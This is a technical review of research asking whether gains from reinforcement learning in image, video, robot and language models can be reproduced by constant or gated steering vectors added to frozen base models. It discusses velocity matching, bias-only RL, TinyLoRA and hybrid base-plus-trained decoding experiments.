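The fitted vectors and the trained weights could use the same route but send different information along it. To test this, the team gave the text-rendering RL-tuned model keys and values from the steered base model. The tuned model kept 95.2% of its gain, compared with 26.4% when the keys and values came from the unsteered base and 44.0% when they came from the base steered with vectors fitted for PickScore. At this point in the network, the fitted vectors can evidently reproduce most of the trained weights' effect, and the match is specific to the skill.

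The arithmetic of attention shows how a constant can have this effect. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text and 1 − m to the image. Let q be its query, d the length of the query and T and I the average values it reads from the text and the image. If a constant adds the same vector δₖ to every text key and δᵥ to every text value, the new share m′ satisfies

m′/(1 − m′) = m/(1 − m) · exp(q·δₖ/√d)

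and the output of the attention head changes by

(m′ − m)(T − I) + m′δᵥ

Two image tokens, one on a shop sign and one in the sky, might each give 20% of their attention to the text. If q·δₖ/√d is 1 for the sign token and 0 for the sky token, the sign token's share rises to about 40% and the sky token's stays at 20%. The sign token's output therefore moves towards T, which contains information about the requested words. Those words are different for every prompt, and the constant only increases how much information the sign token takes from them.

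The formula is an idealization for SD3.5-M, where a normalization step before attention makes the shift differ somewhat between tokens. The team could still test it on Wan2.1, where image tokens attend to the prompt through a separate attention layer whose keys come only from text. Adding the same vector to every key in that layer should have no effect, because it multiplies every token's weight by the same factor. A constant fitted to act only on the keys recovered about 1% of the HPSv3 gain, while one that acted on both keys and values recovered 95%.

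*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* makes a similar distinction between what attention reads and which positions it reads from. It proves that, in a simplified transformer, rank-one changes to the value or output matrices shift the residual stream along a single direction, as a steering vector does. Changes to the query or key matrices redirect attention. A steering vector may still be able to imitate these changes, because in SD3.5-M a constant added in one block redirects attention in the next.

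SD3.5-M has 24 blocks, and removing the vectors from the last eight left 99% of their gain on text rendering and 81% on PickScore. The gain therefore doesn't come simply from copying the final activations, since the base model's last eight blocks run unmodified after the last vector is added.

### The objection that fitting is training

Fitting vectors to the RL-tuned model's predictions is a kind of distillation. A skeptic could say that the team trained the base model again, with a better model as the teacher, instead of extracting anything.

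The full set of vectors has 65 times fewer parameters than the LoRA, and the team shrank it much further by fitting vectors only to the text stream, only for the prediction that uses the prompt, and only in the early steps. The remaining 23 vectors have 0.19% as many parameters as the LoRA and recovered 89.5% of the gain on text rendering and 73.7% on PickScore.

Even 23 vectors contain about 35,000 numbers, so they could store something new despite being few. But the same vectors are used for every prompt and can be fitted on few examples, which suggests they don't. For text rendering, vectors fitted on 64 prompts improved results on new prompts as much as vectors fitted on 10,000. Fitting on only 64 prompts is very unlikely to have stored the spelling of the test phrases in the vectors.

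The controls address the objection more directly:

- **Random vectors.** Random vectors of the same lengths as the fitted ones lowered the PickScore rating by 4.7 points, while the fitted vectors raised it by 1.4.
- **A LoRA of the same size.** The team fitted a LoRA with as many parameters as the vectors, on the same images and for the same number of updates. Its shift can vary with the input, so it should do better if the gain depends on such variation. On the image models and on Wan2.2, the team found no reliable difference. On Wan2.1 the LoRA did much worse, recovering 69.7%.
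- **Random weight changes.** If fitting could imitate any small change to a model, its success on RL-tuned models would mean little. The team replaced part of each trained LoRA with random numbers, scaled to change the predictions by a broadly similar amount, and fitted vectors to the result. The vectors removed 44.0% and 32.6% of the loss for two random changes, compared with 86.5% and 68.8% for the corresponding RL-tuned models.

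A rank-32 LoRA with 65 times as many parameters as the vectors recovered about 98% of the PickScore gain, while the vectors recovered 91% in the same comparison. Some of what the RL-tuned model does may therefore depend on the input in a way that the fitted vectors don't capture.

The team also applied the method to models trained with DreamBooth, which uses supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning to teach an image model to draw a new subject from a few pictures. The team created six fictional people, with ten pictures of each, and trained a LoRA on each person. Fitted vectors recovered 68% to 83% of the gain in facial likeness, while a LoRA of the same size recovered 81% to 91%. On four public DreamBooth LoRAs, the vectors captured the general look of a subject but tended to lose details, such as the painted face of a toy cat.

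This shows that velocity matching doesn't reproduce every kind of training equally well, and that the comparison with a same-size LoRA can detect when the changes need to depend on the input. But unlike the RL runs, DreamBooth is supervised and teaches something the base model could not have known. The second difference may be the one that matters, since Adila and colleagues came within a few points of full supervised fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks with one constant vector per layer. A fairer test of the effect of supervised training would be to fit vectors to a model that had learned to render text from supervised examples.

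An experiment with no teacher best answers the objection. The team froze SD3.5-M, set the vectors to zero and trained only the vectors, using the same reinforcement learning algorithm that had produced the RL-tuned models. These vectors reached 104.6% of the RL gain on text rendering and 103.6% on PickScore. A constant can therefore achieve the whole gain on these two tasks, so the fitted vectors fell short because of the fitting. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trains vectors in language models with a reward for solving mathematics problems.

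The skeptic is still right that the team did not find the fitted vectors inside the RL-tuned model. Taking the average difference in activations is closer to extraction in the ordinary sense, and it recovered between 12% and 79%. Meral and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the RL-tuned models need these vectors to reach their gains. They have shown that constant vectors are sufficient and that researchers can discard the RL-tuned model after fitting, so these gains are portable in the strong sense defined here.

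### Robot policies

In some robot models, researchers can read the constants off exactly, with no need to average or fit. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a short sequence of movements. Like an image generator, it starts from noise and removes it in a few steps. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* examines a component of π0.5 that receives only the number of the current step. From this, it computes three vectors for each attention or MLP layer: a scale s, a shift b and a gate g. If h is the current state and F is the attention or MLP computation, the layer computes

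z = (1 + s) ⊙ norm(h) + b

h′ = h + g ⊙ F(z)

The component never receives the images or the instruction, so its output at a given step is always the same. With five steps, it can produce only five sets of vectors per layer. At any given step, reinforcement learning therefore changes the shift by a constant, b_RL − b_base.

The researchers multiplied this constant by one of four strengths and added it to the base model at all layers and steps. The base model had already learned the tasks through supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the results on five sets of simulated tasks.

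| Tasks | RL gain (percentage points) | Recovered share at strength 1 | Best recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Goal | 10.8 | 15% | 50% (strength 0.5) |
| LIBERO Object | 3.8 | 58% | 89% (strength 2) |
| LIBERO Spatial | 11.6 | 60% | 60% (strength 1) |
| ManiSkill | 46.9 | 28% | 46% (strength 2) |
| MetaWorld | 26.4 | 63% | 63% (strength 1) |

At strength 1, the steered model has exactly the shifts that reinforcement learning produced. The best strength varied across task sets. High strengths overshot on LIBERO Goal, but on ManiSkill, success was still rising at strength 2, the highest the researchers tried, so the best possible share may be higher than 46%. They did not report how random vectors of the same length affect the base model. In a different steering experiment, on the RL-tuned model, random directions had little effect or lowered success.

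The component outputs scale and gate vectors as well as the shift. In another experiment, the researchers kept the whole RL-trained component and returned the attention and MLP weights to their base-model values. This preserved 84% of the RL gain on LIBERO, 97% on ManiSkill and CALVIN (another set of tasks) and slightly more than 100% on MetaWorld. On ManiSkill, the change in shift alone had recovered only 28% at strength 1, so most of the gain there also requires the scale and gate vectors. These multiply the activations, so they are not steering vectors, but, like the shift, they don't depend on the images or the instruction. A developer could therefore store the three sets of vectors for each step and discard all the trained weights.

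The same approach worked much less well on another robot model, GR00T N1.5. Keeping only the changes to the corresponding component preserved 19% of the RL gain, and keeping only the attention and MLP changes preserved 10%. Most of the gain appeared only when both sets of changes were present.

The success with π0.5 is partly due to its design. Reinforcement learning changed a larger fraction of the weights in one component, which can produce only constants, than in the attention and MLP layers. By contrast, in the image and video generators that the robot researchers examined for comparison, attention and MLP layers accounted for roughly 90% to 99% of the weight change, measured by its squared size. One of these generators was the FLUX.1-dev model trained on HPSv2.1. Reinforcement learning had mostly changed weights whose effects vary with the prompt, yet Meral and colleagues recovered 96.3%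 of the gain using constants.

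## Training a fixed vector with reinforcement learning

Meral and colleagues also trained vectors for a frozen image generator directly on the reward, without imitating an RL-tuned model. Others have run similar experiments on language models.

Training a fixed vector with reinforcement learning is a different test from extracting one. If the trained vectors score as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, a constant shift is enough to produce that score. But the two training runs are separate, so the RL-tuned model may reach the score in another way. A recovered share of 100% here means that two independently trained models score equally well, and doesn't show that anything has moved from one to the other.

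### One vector per layer

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer in each of seven language models. Each vector starts at zero and is added to the residual stream at the end of its layer. Reinforcement learning adjusts only these vectors. The reward is 1 if the solution's boxed answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers in total, equal to about 0.0016% of the model's weight count.

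For comparison, the team trained all the weights of each model on the same problems. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, including MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two years of the AIME.

| Base model | Base | Vectors | All weights | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.3% | 23.2% | 22.7% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
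| Qwen2.5-14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.1% | 33.9% | 33.6% | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (already post-trained) | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |

The vectors recovered at least 95% of the gain from full training on every model except Llama-3.1-8B, but this share depends on how well the full training worked. On MATH-500, the vectors raised Qwen2.5-7B from 45.9% to 74.7%, and full training raised it to 77.3%. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another team's reinforcement learning run on the same base model, reached 81.4% or 82.2%, depending on who reported it. The vectors recovered only about 80% of that run's gain, though the comparison is rough because the test settings differed.

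### Where constants fall short

In a second set of experiments, Sinii and colleagues trained four models on either GSM8K or MATH, the larger dataset that MATH-500 comes from. This time they added a rank-4 LoRA, whose shift can differ for every token. The table shows the two models whose vectors fell clearly short on both datasets.

| Base model | Trained and tested on | Base | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
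|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |

The vectors finished 5 to 7 points behind full training, and the LoRA closed between 40% and 85% of that gap. The team concludes that closing the gap requires a shift that varies with the input. That is plausible, but the LoRA also had many more parameters than the vectors, which could explain its advantage instead.

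Vectors and full training can lead to different solutions. After training on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5 points lower on GSM8K with vectors than with full training (73.8% against 78.9%), but 8 points higher on MATH (48.7% against 40.8%), which was not used in training. Models with equal scores in the first table could differ in similar ways.

### Greedy and sampled answers

In the first table, the base models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, while the trained models sampled each token at random according to its probability. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up from the same group, reports both settings for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

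| Decoding | Base | Vectors | All weights | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 14.3% | 42.9% | 43.8% | 97% |
| Greedy | 24.8% | 42.6% | 46.0% | 84% |

The vectors do less well under greedy decoding because full training benefits from it and they do not.

Part of the RL gain consists of making the model less random. Switching the base model from sampling to greedy decoding, with no training, adds 10.5 points, more than a third of the 29.5-point gain from full training when both models sample. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same switch adds 9.8 points, two-thirds of the 14.7-point gain from full training.

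### A vector in a single layer

When every layer has its own vector, it is hard to work out what each vector does, so *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trains only one vector per run. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks, with sampling.

| What reinforcement learning trained | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| A vector in the last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
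| A vector in the second-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| A vector in the best single layer | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| A vector in every layer | 42.9% | 25.8% |
| All weights | 43.8% | 26.4% |

One vector in the best layer recovered almost 90% of the gain in both models, though choosing that layer from about 30 by test score slightly inflates the figure. With greedy decoding, several of the Qwen model's vectors each did as well alone as the full set. The researchers suggest that a single vector can influence the right computations but can't make the model's choice of tokens certain enough for sampling.

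Results depend on the layer where the vector is trained. In the Qwen model, vectors in two neighboring layers near the end reached about 21%, while those in the layers on either side reached 36% to 38%. The researchers traced the problem to a normalization step at the start of the next layer. Training a vector just after that step removed most of the gap.

### The last-layer vector and the word "To"

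No later layer processes a vector in the last layer, so its effect is easy to calculate. Leaving out the final normalization, the scores of the tokens become

token scores = U(h + s) = Uh + Us

where U is the output matrix. The vector adds Us, the same bonus for each token at every position and for every prompt.

The bonus can still matter much more at some positions than at others, because the model converts scores into probabilities. Suppose the bonus for "To" multiplies its odds by 7.4. This raises a probability of 10% to 45%, but it raises a probability of 0.01% to only 0.07%, so the text almost never changes in the second case.

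In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the trained vector pointed more towards "To" than towards any other token, with a cosine similarity of 0.37. On 1,000 problems, it raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, almost entirely at the first position of the answer, where a solution might begin "To solve this problem". The researchers then removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain. With sampling, this was more than a third of the gain from training all the weights, and with greedy decoding it was about half. A user could therefore get this part of the gain by typing "To", without the trained weights or a vector added to the activations.

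In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector mainly promoted "Step", again at the first position, but both the vector and the added word helped less. With greedy decoding, adding the word alone worked better than the vector, probably because the vector keeps favoring "Step" later in the answer, where it does harm. Training on a different set of problems produced vectors that favored the same two words.

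### The second-to-last vector and the MLP

A vector in the second-to-last layer passes through one more block, which has an attention layer followed by an MLP. To find which part produces the extra gain, the researchers added the trained vector at different points in that block of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding it after the block worked about as well as the last-layer vector. Adding it between attention and the MLP kept more than half of the vector's original gain, so the MLP accounts for much of the difference.

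The rest came through the values of a single attention head. Adding the vector only to the input of any one head's queries or keys had little effect. This means that the vector does not need to change which tokens the model attends to. A head's attention weights α₁, α₂, … always add up to 1, so adding a constant c to every value v gives

α₁(v₁ + c) + α₂(v₂ + c) + … = (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …) + c

The head's output shifts by c regardless of where it attends, so the effect is the same as adding a constant just before the MLP. The researchers confirmed this by training a new vector there, which reached 38.8%, slightly more than the original vector's 36.9%. In Llama, no single head explained the effect, but a vector trained just before the MLP again matched the original.

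This vector also promoted "To" at the start of the answer. Later in the answer, it made the model more likely to write "calculations" where it would have written "solution", which may keep the model from finishing too early. It also favored line breaks and the "#" that starts a Python comment, both of which often come before a step of working.

### Vectors in earlier layers

Most of the best single vectors are in earlier layers, where the mechanism is less clear. They don't seem to work by reproducing the vectors that later layers would have learned. The researchers measured the shift that each vector caused in every later layer and found that it was nearly at right angles to that layer's own learned vector.

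The first layer's vector in the Qwen model also begins as the same shift for every token but does not stay constant. One layer later, the shift at each token had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 to the mean shift. This fell to 0.31 near the end of the network, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer. The base model's layers therefore turn a constant shift into changes that depend heavily on the input, which helps explain why a constant vector can achieve so much more in an early or middle layer than in the last one.

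Vectors from all the layers before the last had similar average effects on the network's final state. These effects had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to each other, but only about 0.21 to the last-layer vector. The earlier-layer vectors therefore do something other than promote an opening word, though the researchers have not worked out what.

Sinii and colleagues tried to interpret the vectors in a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K by listing the tokens closest to each one. An AI model then sorted the lists into topics. The layer 2 vector was close to programming terms and names, the layer 17 vector to words such as "correctness" and "necessity", and the layer 30 vector to "because" and "therefore". The labels for the later layers sound relevant to reasoning, but the method doesn't account for how subsequent layers transform the shift each vector produces. Early shifts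 change a lot through this processing, so the layer 2 labels in particular are weak evidence of that vector's effect.

### Thirteen parameters

A weight change can have far fewer parameters than a steering vector. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which builds its updates from parts of the original weights. For each matrix W, the method finds the two strongest input directions, R, and the corresponding output directions, L, with their strengths, Σ. The update is

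ΔW = LΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Rᵀ

where the P's are fixed random two-by-two matrices. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, and many matrices can share them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had post-training, all 196 matrices shared 13 numbers.

For an input z, the shift ΔWz contains Rᵀz, which measures how strongly z points along the two input directions. The shift therefore varies with the input, even though training set only 13 numbers. A single steering vector for the same model has 3,584 numbers but adds the same shift to every input. We therefore can't tell from the number of trained parameters whether a gain is a constant shift in activations.

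Training the 13 parameters with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, and training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same parameter counts reached only 83% and 84%. When the team trained on harder problems, training 13 parameters recovered an average of 66% of the gain from full reinforcement learning across six benchmarks, and training 196 recovered 87%.

Much of the 15-point gain on GSM8K in the first experiment may come from the model adapting to how that experiment posed the problems and graded the answers. The untrained model scored 76% there, but the experiment with harder problems used a GSM8K baseline of 88.2% for the same model, taken from another group's published results. Training 13 parameters raised that score to 91.8%.

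### Equal budgets and unlabeled problems

Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, compared vectors and LoRA with 100,352 parameters each. They computed the reward without using correct answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a solution earned +1 if its answer matched the most common one and −1 otherwise. They trained and tested on the same MATH-500 problems.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the vectors raised accuracy from 45.9% to 76.7%, compared with 69.3% for the LoRA and 77.0% for training all the weights. They also slightly outperformed vectors that the team trained with correct answers to reproduce the work of Sinii and colleagues. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors reached 79.5%, the LoRA 78.8%, and full training 83.8%. On these 7B models, the LoRA gained no advantage from being able to vary its shift with the input.

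Vakada and colleagues explain the differences with the gradient g, the direction in parameter space along which the expected reward rises fastest. If training can change only some parameters, it can follow only the part of g that involves them, Pg. For a small enough step size η, one step raises the expected reward by at least

(η/2)‖Pg‖²

The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. The team trained a vector in each of nine layers separately, with the same number of parameters each time, and found that ‖Pg‖² differed by orders of magnitude between layers and predicted which would train well, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The bound covers only a single step, and nine layers is a small sample, but the result fits the large differences between layers in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*.

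Vakada and colleagues also tested the same vectors on 4,500 MATH problems that were not used in training. The vectors raised accuracy from 46.3% to 70.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 52.5% to 75.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the gains were not limited to the 500 training problems.

### Does a small update mean that little was learned?

Morris and colleagues suggest that the base model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and that training changes only its style, for instance by making its answers longer. Several results above support this. Adding one word produced a large part of the gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Vectors trained on the school problems of GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 1.5% to 48.7% on MATH, although school problems can hardly have taught it competition mathematics. In the experiments by Vakada and colleagues, taking the most common of several answers from the untrained Qwen2.5-7B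 gave 73.4% on MATH-500, close to the 77.0% from full training.

But the small number of parameters is weaker evidence than it seems. Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, too few to store much mathematics. The 100,352 numbers in a set of steering vectors take up about 200 kilobytes, about as much as a 35,000-word text, so their size alone doesn't rule out that they store something new. A small update can also have a large effect, because its effect depends on the rest of the network.

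The reward more directly limits how much a run can teach the model. As Morris and colleagues point out, a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer. Their GSM8K run went through about 7,500 problems three times, with four answers per problem each time, so its rewards provided at most about 90,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Training every weight in the model would not have changed this limit, but a longer run could provide more information.

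Morris and colleagues also found that Qwen models need updates only about a tenth as large as Llama models do to reach the same performance. With an update of 100 parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 74% on GSM8K and a similar Llama model 60%. The team notes that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems, in which case a small update could be enough to bring out memorized solutions. The test on 4,500 other MATH problems doesn't rule this out, because they come from the same public collection. However, vectors also raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 1.1% to 70.4%, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

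There is less evidence outside mathematics. Vakada and colleagues trained vectors in a Qwen model that accepts images. On questions about diagrams, the vectors recovered 71% of the gain from full training, and on visual logic puzzles they recovered 68%. On visual mathematics problems, the vectors raised the score by 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for full training.

The gains in these experiments are also modest on the hardest problems. On the 2024 AIME, full training by Sinii and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 16.7% to 25.7% and Qwen2.5-7B from 13.3% to 13.6%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained 62.3 points on the same competition, and these experiments don't test whether constant vectors could produce a gain that large.

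## Vectors that need to be switched on at the right moment

The steering vectors described so far act on every token. But a worked solution contains different kinds of steps, such as restating the problem, calculating and checking a result. A vector that makes a base model check its work could help after a doubtful result but hurt elsewhere, because the model would keep checking instead of moving on. Some gains from reinforcement learning may therefore need more than a constant vector but less than a full weight change. Each vector works in the base model, but a mechanism has to control when it is added.

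If the trained model has to decide when to switch on each vector, the gain isn't portable in the strong sense. The vectors would still be evidence that the base model can carry out each step once something triggers it. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, whose final version appeared in 2026, draws this conclusion about reinforcement learning from the most detailed experiment on gated vectors.

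### Sorting sentences into categories

The researchers first needed a list of the kinds of steps a trained model takes. They collected each model's answers to about 12,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and split the answers into about 430,000 sentences. They averaged the activations within each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a fixed list. For an input x, it computes

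z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line gives every direction a score, keeps the K highest scores and sets the others to zero. The second line multiplies each remaining direction by its score and adds the results to a constant, b_dec. Training minimizes the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², so the autoencoder learns the directions that best account for the differences between sentences. Most sparse autoencoders have a very large number of directions, but these had only 5 to 15, with K = 3, so they in effect sorted the sentences into a few overlapping groups.

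Another language model then read examples from each group and wrote a title and description for it. The groups for one small model included "Arithmetic Computation", "Symbol and Term Definitions" and "Answer Declarations". The groups don't seem to be accidents of training, because when the researchers retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, 93% of the directions in one run closely matched a direction in another. A person also labeled 15 groups without seeing the titles, and these labels fully matched the titles for 8 groups and partly matched them for 6.

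### Fitting the vectors and running the hybrid

The autoencoder's directions describe the trained model's activations, and adding them to the base model might do nothing useful, so the researchers fitted a new vector for each category in the base model. They ran the base model on the trained model's answers to 9,794 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and marked every position where the base model's most likely next token differed from the token in the answer. At each marked position, they used the autoencoder to find the category that scored highest in the trained model's activations. They then adjusted that category's vector to make the trained model's token more probable in the base model.

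A second small network sets the strength. If h is the base model's residual stream and c is the category, the steered state is

h′ = h + α(h, c) · V_c

where V_c is the category's vector and α is the strength. The intervention takes place about 37% of the way through the layers. Because α depends on h, this is slightly more than a gated vector. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 15 vectors contain about 54,000 numbers, while the network that sets the strength has about 1.8 million.

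The resulting system, which the paper calls a hybrid model, writes an answer one token at a time:

1. Both models read the text so far, and each computes its most likely next token.
2. If the two tokens are the same, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they differ, the autoencoder reads the trained model's activations and selects a category.
4. The software adds that category's vector to the base model's residual stream, and the hybrid writes the token that the steered base model then ranks highest.
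5. Both models read the new token, and the process repeats.

One example problem was to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, got it wrong. The hybrid first got 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1, and reached the correct answer, 17. The software had steered about 12% of the tokens, using six categories.

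### Results on nine pairs of models

The researchers tested nine models. Four were Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, trained by reinforcement learning alone, and four were DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, trained by distillation alone. The ninth, QwQ-32B, had supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and the average recovered share on three tests: MATH-500, GSM8K and 1,000 other MATH problems. For the distilled models and QwQ-32B, the recovered share is a share of the gain from all their training.

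| Base model | Trained model | Base | Hybrid | Trained | Tokens steered | Average recovered share, three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 5.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 4.9% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 5.9% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 12.2% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 12.0% | −2% |
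| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 12.5% | −3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill-14B | 63.4% | 69.5% | 97.0% | 12.9% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 23.4% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 22.7% | 20% |

The four RL-trained pairs recovered 76% on average, with vectors applied to 5% to 12% of tokens. The paper gives 11% for distillation, which matches its results only if QwQ-32B counts as a distilled model. The four purely distilled pairs average about 8%.

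The 76% covers both easy and hard problems, and the hybrids recovered more of the RL gain on the easy ones. On the school problems of GSM8K, the hybrids for ORZ-7B and ORZ-32B recovered 88% and 94% of the gain. On the two sets of competition problems, they recovered between 49% and 60%.

Part of the gain may also come from prompting. The trained models received an instruction to reason step by step, while the base models and hybrids received only a request to answer the question, so that any reasoning in the hybrids would come from the vectors and not from the prompt. But a better prompt might have raised the base model's score without any vectors, as adding the word "To" did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

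### What the ablations rule out

The researchers removed parts of the hybrid for ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B and averaged the results over GSM8K and MATH-500. The full hybrid recovered about 77% for both models.

Replacing the fitted vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the unsteered base models, with recovered shares of −28% and −13%. Disturbing the base model at the right moments is therefore not enough. Choosing the categories at random as well, which left only the predicted strengths intact, gave shares of −8% and −1%, so the large network that sets the strengths can't produce the gain by itself.

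Adding the fitted vectors at the right positions but choosing their category at random preserved only 20% to 28% of the gain. The trained model therefore determines which vector to add as well as when to add one, and most of the gain depends on adding the right vector.

With vectors at random positions, the share fell to −8% for ORZ-1.5B but only to 28% for ORZ-32B, so more than a third of the hybrid's effect remained in the larger model without correct timing.

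These results show that the fitted directions matter and that the trained model's signals matter. They don't show how much information those signals contain.

### Does the trained model supply only the timing?

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities that the base model already has. The hybrid supports this conclusion only if the trained model does little more than decide which kind of step comes next. But the trained model also processes the whole text and checks every token. In the RL-trained pairs, the hybrid wrote about 88% to 95% of its tokens without steering, and every one of those was also the trained model's first choice.

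Suppose the base model is about to write that 7 × 8 is 54, while the trained model's most likely token is 56. This difference triggers a vector at the point where the base model's arithmetic is wrong. The vector is the same for every calculation, so it can't contain the number 56, but it lets the base model choose again only when its first choice differs from the trained model's. A rule that only detected calculations would also trigger the vector when the base model was right.

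The researchers argue that a handful of vectors on a few tokens carries too little information to produce correct answers by manipulating the text. This argument is weak because a correct answer takes little information. In a 500-token solution with 6% of tokens steered, there are 30 choices among 15 categories, which can carry up to 117 bits. A whole number below 1,000 needs about 10 bits. The hybrid probably doesn't pass on answers this way, since nothing in the training encourages it to, but the small number of vectors doesn't rule it out.

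A useful comparison would skip the vectors and copy the trained model's token wherever the two models differ. The paper doesn't include this test, but *Sparse but Critical* reports a similar one on Qwen2.5-32B. The base model wrote the answer, and the RL-tuned model supplied the next token whenever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set threshold. The table counts only the tokens that changed, averaged per answer.

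| RL-tuned model | Test | Tokens changed | Base | Base with copied tokens | RL-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% | 25.5% |
| SimpleRL | AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% | over 14% | 12.7% |
| DAPO | AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% | 44.8% |
| DAPO | AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% | over 33% | 32% |

Copying a small fraction of the tokens recovered essentially the whole RL gain, even though the base model's activations changed only through the text it read. Replacing tokens at random positions helped much less. Conversely, when the base model supplied about 5% of the tokens in the SimpleRL model's answers to AIME 2024, accuracy fell to the base model's level. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* similarly traces most of the gap between a small base model and a stronger reasoning model to about 8% of words, mostly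 early ones that set the plan. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a base model also did better when a simplified version of the RL-tuned model wrote the opening tokens of its answer.

The gain therefore lies in the positions where the models differ, and the trained model can supply all of it by writing the tokens there itself. The hybrid's vectors do something harder, since the base model still has to produce the token, which makes their partial success more impressive. But "when" is too narrow a description of what reinforcement learning adds, because the RL-tuned model selects particular words at these positions.

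The base model usually ranked the selected words highly already. Where the two models' probabilities differed strongly, the RL-tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time for SimpleRL and more than 80% for DAPO. Many of the substitutions would look interchangeable to a human reader, yet they led to different solutions. In these runs, reinforcement learning probably taught the model which of several plausible continuations to choose at a few important points. This supports the claim that the base model could already carry out most of the steps, but the trained model contributes a long series of specific choices rather than a simple schedule.

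One more control would help separate the two. At each difference, the hybrid could write the base model's second choice. If that recovered much of the gain, most of the benefit would come from the trained model rejecting the base model's first choice, and the category vectors would matter less than they appear to.

### Reinforcement learning compared with distillation

The researchers think recovery is low for distilled models because distillation teaches a model new steps, while reinforcement learning favors steps it can already take. Another possible explanation is that distillation changes the model more, and a few vectors in one layer may be able to reproduce only small changes.

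The best-controlled comparison is between ORZ-32B and R1-Distill-32B, which share a base model. Their gains on MATH-500 are similar, at 34.7 and 36.5 percentage points, but the hybrids recovered 60% of ORZ-32B's gain and only 15% of R1-Distill-32B's. The size of the gain therefore can't explain the difference in recovery. The comparison at 1.5 billion parameters is less controlled because the base models differ and the distilled model scores far higher than the RL-trained one.

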